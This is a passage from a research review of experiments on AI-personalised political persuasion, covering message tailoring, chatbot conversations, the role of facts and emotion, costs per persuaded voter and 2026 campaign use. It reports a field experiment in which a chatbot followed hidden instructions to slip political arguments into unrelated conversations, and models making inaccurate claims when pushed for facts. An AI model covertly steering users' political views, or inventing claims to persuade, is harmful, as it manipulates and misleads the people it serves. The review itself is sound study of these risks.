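Surprisingly, tailoring can make a message worse. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may depend little on who is reading. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged or stereotyped its readers, as it may have done when writing in a party's voice. Matz and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave ChatGPT a full personality profile. It wrote a separate sentence for each trait, so they went back to using one trait at a time. A 200-word message that uses several sentences on the reader's age and religion also has less space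 for its best argument.

Argyle and colleagues preregistered the prediction that customised messages would persuade people more than generic ones. In May 2024 they recruited 3,681 Americans for two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position. Some participants read a generic message, some read one based on their traits and beliefs, and others talked with the model. Each participant answered the same three questions before and after the message or conversation.

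The messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the customised ones did about as well as the generic ones. Argyle and colleagues calculated that the experiments could reliably detect a difference of 2 points and probably one of 1.5. That is good precision for groups of a few hundred people, and it was possible because the researchers measured the change in each person's opinion, which varies much less between people than the opinions themselves.

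They also checked whether customising had changed the arguments or only their presentation, which makes the result more relevant to emotional tailoring than most. They had a later model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each message in one sentence. They then mapped both the full messages and the summaries using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The full generic and customised messages formed separate clusters, but their summaries overlapped almost completely.

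GPT-4 therefore seems to have made much the same argument to everyone but presented it differently, which is roughly what emotional tailoring would do. If presentation alone could add several points, this experiment had a fair chance of detecting the effect. However, a one-sentence summary leaves out supporting points and examples, which may have differed a lot. Nobody measured the emotions in the messages either, so the presentation may have varied in other ways but not in emotion.

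### Where the disagreement comes from

With the main experiments side by side, the results look less contradictory:

| Messages | Matched on | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested video advertisements | One trait, such as party | Best single advertisement | Support for a policy | About 70% more effect |
| Climate speeches by ChatGPT | Moral values or ideology | Speeches for other values | Ratings and hypothetical donations | Ratings usually higher, donations mixed |
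| Rome and sneaker advertisements by ChatGPT | Personality | Generic advertisements | Ratings and willingness to pay | Higher for Rome, unclear for sneakers |
| Facebook advertisements rephrased by ChatGPT | Openness | Advertisements that fit less well | Ratings | Slightly higher |
| GPT-4 messages on four issues | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Opinion | No gain on average, worse on two issues |
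| GPT-4 messages on immigration and schools | Traits and beliefs | Generic message | Change of opinion | No clear gain |

The results depend mostly on which outcome is measured and which message is used for comparison. Personality matching looks most effective when people rate a message and when the alternative is a message written for somebody else. Two experiments had GPT-4 write for individual readers, measured the readers' opinions and included a generic message. Neither found a clear gain. Studies that use ratings also tend to use a message written for somebody else as the comparison, so it is hard to say which matters more.

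Tappin and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, since they measured support for a policy and still found that targeting beat the best single message. The most likely reason is that their model had data on how thousands of people had reacted to each video, while GPT-4 had to guess from a description of the reader. If so, language models have sped up the writing of messages, which was already the easier part of targeting. A model can write the Measure 12 leaflet in fifty registers in a few minutes, but somebody still has to find out which version works on which readers, and that took Tappin and colleagues 23,000 participants.

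Another possible explanation is that the unsuccessful experiments matched messages to the wrong traits. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT experiments, argued this in a letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. They wrote that a null result was unsurprising with simple demographics, and that psychological characteristics are richer. They also doubted that GPT-4 had personalised the messages enough.

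Hackenburg and Margetts accept the second point. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. But they find the first point puzzling, because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes, and because campaigns have these facts about voters, while a trait such as openness to experience is much harder to look up.

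Both sides have reasonable arguments about traits, but none of these experiments settles the question. That would require a large study that compares political messages written for a personality with a generic message of equal quality, and measures opinion before and after. The experiments by Matz and colleagues mostly had between 120 and 471 participants, enough to show that extraverts prefer an advertisement written for extraverts but far too few to detect a one-point change of opinion.

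The effects of personalisation clearly vary, so it is sensible to ask when it works. But researchers who look at enough conditions will find some in which it seems to work. Hackenburg and Margetts checked several groups of readers and found that people aged 46 or older responded better to tailored messages than younger people did. This difference may be real, but another experiment needs to find the same before anyone plans a campaign around it.

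Teeny and Matz have since created a framework for studying how people use generative AI in personalised persuasion. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, Teeny calls the technology "the industrialization of influence". That fairly describes its cost, but generic messages are just as cheap, so the low cost doesn't show that personalised messages are worth more.

### Donations, products and hostile comments

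More recent experiments have used better measures or newer models, but mostly outside politics. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then could keep a real ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. From each source, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone very different. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, this last post might be one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

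In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, and badly matched posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, personalised posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts. The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about a quarter of a cent per post.

The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so it doesn't prove that a newer model can personalise well. The human-written posts were new, written by ordinary Americans for people like themselves, with a bonus to compete for. Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference in how much personalising helped GPT-4.5 and the human writers, so the improvement since the first experiment could be due to the new writers, the new participants or chance. Readers also rated GPT-4.5's personalised and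 generic posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). Its badly matched posts scored 4.55, so the clearest effect was again that posts were less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong reader.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared AI with human experts as writers of product advertisements. In the first test, with 400 people, both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Participants chose the AI's advertisements 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. In the second test, with 800 people, the advertisements used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and participants chose the AI's 59.1 percent of the time. A model can evidently match experts at writing for a personality, but these results don't show whether personalising an advertisement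 makes it more effective.

Counterspeech, which is closer to politics than advertising is, means replying to hateful or abusive comments in the hope of calming or changing the person who wrote them. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama 2 to write replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 set-ups. Some gave the model only the comment, while others added the earlier conversation, ten of the user's previous posts, or a summary of the user's style and interests.

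Raters found replies based on simple combinations of the conversation and the user's history more suitable and more persuasive than generic ones. Several other ways of adapting the replies made them worse. Because so many set-ups were compared, some could have done better by chance, so the successful combination needs to be tested again. The raters were people recruited online, not the users who had posted the abuse. Cima and colleagues mention an earlier field experiment that observed such users. In that experiment, replies written for the specific post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

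None of these newer experiments varied emotional tone by itself. Caffier and colleagues came closest to asking for this when they told GPT-4.5 to tailor the "tone, language, and message" to the audience, but all three could change at once, and even the generic posts could use emotional language. Cima and colleagues examined whether a reply's emotional profile was related to how persuasive raters found it, but they did not assign the emotions. An angry reply may have seemed more or less persuasive because of its anger, or because it answered a different kind of comment.

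## Persuasive conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can ask people what they care about, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess. If someone objects that Measure 12 costs too much, the chatbot's next message can address the cost rather than other issues. In the largest experiments, chatbots persuaded people more than static messages did. Giving the chatbots information about the person in advance added very little, even though conversation seems like the setting where tailoring should work best. Telling them to use more facts usually added more.

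### The British experiments

Most of the evidence on personalised conversations comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British participants (about 42,000 individuals, as some took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

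Conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with a 200-word static message and by about 9 points in conversation. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but in much smaller experiments. Some of the gain may come from the extra time and words, since a nine-minute chat contains much more argument than one short message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

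Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models further on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with data on the participant. These data included the rating and explanation, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the issue's importance to the participant. In the third, a model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising one. In a randomly chosen half of the conversations, the second model was also given the personal data.

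Pooled across all three methods, personalising added only 0.43 points to a base effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes made a bigger difference:

| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
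| Picking the best of at least 12 drafts (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The gain of 0.43 points measures the benefit of having this information before the conversation starts. It does not measure the full benefit of adapting to a person, because a chatbot without the data could still adapt once the person began typing. Someone who worries about the cost of new pipes, for example, will usually say so. Adapting during the conversation could therefore still help a lot. The small gain mainly suggests that a campaign with a detailed voter database has little advantage over one without.

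The experiments also cannot isolate emotional tailoring, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary emotional register on its own.

### Facts against psychological strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to focus on facts and evidence. Others asked for psychological strategies, such as telling stories, pointing out that similar people agree, or moral reframing. One used deep canvassing, a method from doorstep campaigning in which the canvasser draws out the other person's views and listens to them before arguing.

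With the information prompt, the models moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which gave them no strategy. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

This casts some doubt on the theory that messages persuade by fitting a reader's values. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they tested these strategies only with language models carrying them out. Deep canvassing may work because people appreciate being listened to, and they may appreciate it less from a machine. A chatbot that spends its first few turns asking questions also has fewer left to make its case. None of the eight prompts singled out an emotion such as anger or hope, so the psychological strategies' poor results provide little evidence about how emotional register affects persuasion.

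### Counting the claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim in the conversations, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law does. It found 466,769. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of opinion change. Using all the personal data changed opinions by about as much as one or two additional claims would at that rate.

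The experiments randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, so something else about the information prompt could explain its success. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. More convincingly, persuasion and the number of claims also rose together when the researchers changed other things. For example, picking the best of many drafts increased both in open-weight models, although nobody had told the model choosing the drafts to look for facts. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion between experimental conditions.

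These gains came with lower accuracy. A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it followed the information prompt, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

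Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of Meta's Llama to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for inaccurate claims is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones that help its case.

### A debate in which personal data helped

The best result for personalised conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms with another participant or with GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

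The results are in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
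| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents and corresponds to an average difference of only about 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a 0–100 scale. The effect of tailoring is the difference between the first two rows, where personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. With 150 people in each group and a p-value of 0.04, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to more than a doubling of the odds.

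Chance may explain part of the gap between this result and the 0.43 points in Britain, because the debate experiment was much smaller. The designs also differed in ways that could make personal data more useful in a debate.

In Britain, participants told the chatbot their actual views. Salvi's participants defended a side they had not chosen, so the debate revealed little about what they believed, and facts about their background may have helped GPT-4 make up for this. GPT-4 also wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages. When messages are that short, it matters which argument comes first, whereas a chatbot with ten turns and no tight limit on length can present most of the good arguments to everyone.

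Participants in the debates also argued for a position themselves, which can make people believe in it more. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to shift towards the side they had just defended. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from stopping people from persuading themselves, which a voter reading about Measure 12 would not be doing. On the most divisive topics, the advantage over human opponents was no longer statistically significant.

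Salvi and colleagues also used software to score GPT-4's texts for emotional tone, analytical language, choice of pronouns and other features. The scores were much the same whether or not GPT-4 had personal data. The researchers suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 brought up. If so, even the strongest evidence for personalised conversation shows the effect of choosing better arguments, with little change in tone.

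### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on people who were about to vote. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had information on which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote, and which issue they cared about and why. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. In the experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding that aim.

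Two language models then coded each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. Several involve emotion, including stimulating anger, stimulating enthusiasm, and listening with empathy. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive.

This is very weak evidence about what an angry chatbot could do. In the US and Canada, Lin and colleagues told the models to be positive, respectful and fact-based, so there were presumably few angry conversations to code. A chatbot might also appeal to emotion mostly when its facts have failed to persuade someone, which would make emotion look ineffective even if it helped.

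The randomised comparisons are more informative. In Canada and Poland, researchers instructed some of the models not to use facts and evidence. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that this cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Conversations with a chatbot supporting the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without. The Polish figure refers to the effect on support for the candidates; the share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate did not differ significantly between versions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reasonably object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally, so the drop may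 exaggerate how much the facts themselves contribute.

The Polish experiment also included a version of the chatbot without personalisation. It used less empathetic listening, storytelling and rapport-building, so removing the personal data changed the chatbot's manner as well as its content. Even so, its effect on how people said they would vote was not significantly different from that of the personalised version.

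Personalisation may have mattered more for turnout. The personalised chatbot made supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the Civic Coalition candidate, 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote. This effect disappeared without personalisation. But supporters of his rival Karol Nawrocki showed no increase even with the personalised chatbot, and Lin and colleagues ran many such comparisons, so the result could easily be a fluke.

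### Expert debaters and a slowed-down chatbot

If chatbots are more persuasive than people because they can supply more facts, they should lose that advantage when they have to write like people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using newer models and much better human opponents.

The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI, using the information prompt, moved it 6.0 points more in the same experiment. On average, a debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

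Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. This is roughly consistent with the rise of about half a point expected from the British estimate of 0.30 points per claim.

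The researchers then restricted some of the chatbots to the length and speed of a human debater. Their advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6), and their claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This is stronger evidence for the claims explanation than the British experiments, because the researchers changed how much the AI could write. But they changed length, speed and number of claims together, and a long message that arrives instantly may also persuade by leaving people less time to think of objections. Participants' ratings suggest that information mattered. Under the limits, scores for strength of argument and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while the score for feeling understood fell by about 7. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

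Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. If every claim added 0.30 points, 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by only 4.2. If a campaign has already given voters a dozen good facts about Measure 12, another dozen will probably persuade them less than the first.

The British experiments left open whether psychological strategies fail only because machines are bad at them. The human conversations also provide some evidence on this. In 71 percent of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. People chose their own strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strategy, but it gives little support to the idea that human warmth would have made the psychological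 strategies succeed.

Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

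### The same prompt in seven models

Chen and colleagues gave the British information prompt to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The chatbots argued about raising the minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side:

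| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT, because the drop was large and appeared in both experiments. In the first experiment, the gains for Claude and Grok were less than 1 point, well within the margin of error. Telling a model to use facts therefore does not reliably make it more persuasive. With the information prompt, GPT-5 went from the most persuasive model in its experiment to the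 least persuasive.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Urging people to do something, such as calling their state representative, was associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic prompt. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

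These ratings don't refute the claims explanation, because they measure how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many separate claims a chatbot made. The chatbots also typically wrote only 600 to 750 words over a whole conversation, far less than those that faced the debaters. GPT may have used that space for statistics, leaving less room for whatever had made it persuasive before. Two issues are also few to compare with 707, so both results could be right about the conversations they cover.

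### From opinions to signatures

The argument for relying on facts is also much weaker when a campaign wants people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

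In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 responses, the researchers compared eight strategies for the model. One was to stir people's emotions, a rare test of emotion in conversation. Others were to help people plan when and how they would act, or to start with a small commitment and build up. The information prompt changed opinions of the petitions the most but increased signatures the least, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The emotional prompt's effect on signatures fell between these, and the differences between strategies were modest.

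How well a strategy changed opinions did not correlate significantly with how well it got signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign for Measure 12 therefore has less reason to prefer factual arguments to emotional ones if it wants signatures from supporters than if it wants to convert opponents. The experiment did not test whether an emotional appeal has to match the reader to work.

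## An eight-week field experiment and the 2026 campaigns

Outside experiments like these, people mostly use chatbots for things other than politics, and they can ignore a campaign's texts. Persuasion therefore depends on both how many people a message reaches and how it affects those who read it. For this reason, Simon (2026) expects in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning models' persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks.

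### A chatbot with private instructions

In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a general-purpose chatbot to use for whatever they liked. Their paper, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes what happened when the chatbot began to argue about universal basic income. After about four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

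| Group | People | What they got for eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot that quietly argued against their view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | The unmodified chatbot |
| Single conversation | 632 | The unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey |

The model had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about basic income to conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted. A supporter of basic income who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get the budget, plus a remark that basic income is one idea for such situations but would be very expensive.

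The eight-week treatment moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point on a 0–100 scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or roughly 12 points. The share of people who supported the policy shifted by 1 percentage point after the eight-week treatment and by 21 after the single conversation. The 0.034 shift was statistically significant, but the 1-percentage-point shift in support was not distinguishable from zero.

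### Few openings, and little effect when they came

Most participants rarely saw the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. The researchers chose the topic because it would come up more often than most. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. The researchers also added a daily news digest and conversation starters, which created more openings to raise the topic. A company trying to shift opinion on abortion would have had far fewer chances.

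Low exposure explains only part of the result, however. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who got the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. (The increase is less than 60 points, presumably because the unmodified chatbot sometimes made the same argument.) If the instruction affected only people who got the argument, dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect on them:

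$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

Velez and colleagues report an estimate of 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth treatment. The stealth treatment's low exposure explains a factor of about two, and its weaker effect on the people it reached explains the remaining factor of five.

The effect was weaker partly because the chatbot said so little about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were persuasive when the whole conversation was about basic income. In a pilot with 1,000 people from an online panel, such conversations moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively.

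Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. Among the 24 percent of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the survey, the effect on people it reached was 0.14, twice the figure for the whole group. This is only suggestive, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. But if the effect of the open conversation had faded to about 40 percent of its initial size after a month, as it did for the British conversations, it would also have been about 0.14. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

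They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening, then checked whether people with more predicted openings changed their opinions more. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the bottom third, yet their opinions changed no more. This is weak evidence that extra conversations don't help, because if each one had helped equally, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

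Even this restrained approach made people somewhat suspicious. The stealth group was more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them (by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations). It was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. A company could push harder to get a larger effect, but it would probably lose more users.

The experiment could have underestimated the effect for several reasons. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used this chatbot for only a few weeks. The experiment could also have overestimated the effect, because many people have no firm view on basic income.

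The chatbot tailored its position to each person by always taking the opposite side, but it had no instruction to tailor its tone. The experiment therefore does not test emotional tailoring. It does suggest that tone would have had little effect in this setting, because the entire message moved opinion by about 1 point.

### Informing and arguing

A chatbot might also influence people without anyone intending it, since models tend to favour one side of many political questions. The persuasion experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested this with 1,523 Americans, who gave their views on proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On some topics they first discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes, and on others they gave their view without a discussion. The researchers picked models that had leaned clearly left or right on the topic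 in earlier tests. In some conversations they told the model to argue for a side, and in others they told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

Models instructed to argue for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards it than uninstructed models did. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. A model told to present both sides had no detectable effect either. The operator's instructions therefore seem to matter much more than the model's own leanings, at least over three minutes, though small effects could still add up over years of use.

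Like the stealth group, participants in this experiment did not know that some of the models had instructions to argue, so secrecy alone can't explain why stealth persuasion was so weak. The more important difference is probably that these participants had to think about the policy for three minutes, whereas the stealth group wanted help with something else.

People also moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party's side. That would fit the idea that partisans are more open to arguments from their own camp, but the result concerns the position argued, not the tone. The researchers had predicted no difference, and the difference in their pilot had been in the opposite direction, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

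### What campaigns did in 2026

Campaigns can start conversations with voters by text and let a model handle the replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that before the November elections, a person usually wrote and sent the first text, and a model took over if the voter answered. One provider, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with roughly 50 more by July 2026. It trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), and voters can text the number back for the rest of the campaign.

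CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that by late October a growing number of campaigns were trying AI-powered text conversations with voters. They used the conversations to record what voters cared about and, in some cases, to try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

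Few voters respond. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the business, told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He also said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply. Both figures could be right, since one person may get several texts and a reply of "stop" does not count as a conversation. Of those who reply, 10 to 20 percent exchange ten or more messages.

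Companies train these chatbots to sound like the candidate, and the chatbots personalise the conversation by answering whatever the voter asks. None of these reports describes a campaign adjusting the emotional tone of its messages to each reader. This is weak evidence that no campaign did so, since the companies told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public, and a campaign worker who asks a model for an angrier draft leaves no public record.

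Campaigns also spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups and that spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000.

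The $187 million is the cost of showing the advertisements to people, so it reveals very little about whether they worked or whether anyone tailored them. Earlier figures suggest that most were ordinary mass advertising. In mid-October, when the total stood at $137 million, Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI. If both figures cover the same advertisements, campaigns spent an average of about $620,000 on each. A campaign that was writing thousands of versions for small groups would spend far less per version. (More than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.)

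### The price of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than conventional advertising. They began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 people, in which chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. For example, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

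The chatbots had instructions to acknowledge people's emotions, build rapport and adapt to each reply. This is closer to emotional tailoring than a fixed video can get, yet it gave the chatbots no advantage. The comparison doesn't isolate tone, since a video and a text conversation differ in almost every other way.

The researchers then estimated what it costs to get someone to watch a video or talk to a chatbot, partly by buying advertisements on Facebook's parent company Meta that invited people to chat. "Persuaded voter" here means one additional person who supports the policy a month later:

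| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

According to Hedrih's summary in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), the published version puts the cost at $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods.

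This apparent advantage for chatbots depends almost entirely on Chen and colleagues' assumption that advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their survey effect in the real world, while chatbots would keep all of it. The 1 percent was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. The median guess was 14 percent, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertising becomes cheaper than chatbots once it keeps more than about 2 percent of its effect. Chatbots probably lose less of their effect than advertisements, because someone who chooses to chat is at least paying attention. But they probably lose some, and Chen and colleagues say that their estimate may overstate how well chatbots work.

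Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The survey panel has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so chatbots that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, even if it were only 1 percent as effective as the chatbots. Chen and colleagues calculate that recruiting people through Meta advertisements could persuade 57,000 voters, but only if the advertisements reached half of all American adults and the chatbots kept their full effect.

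The campaign texts led to about one conversation for every 100 attempts, a similar rate to the Meta advertisement. If Vector Political's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations had worked as well as those in the survey experiment, they would have persuaded 1,000 to 1,500 people.

### A million recipients

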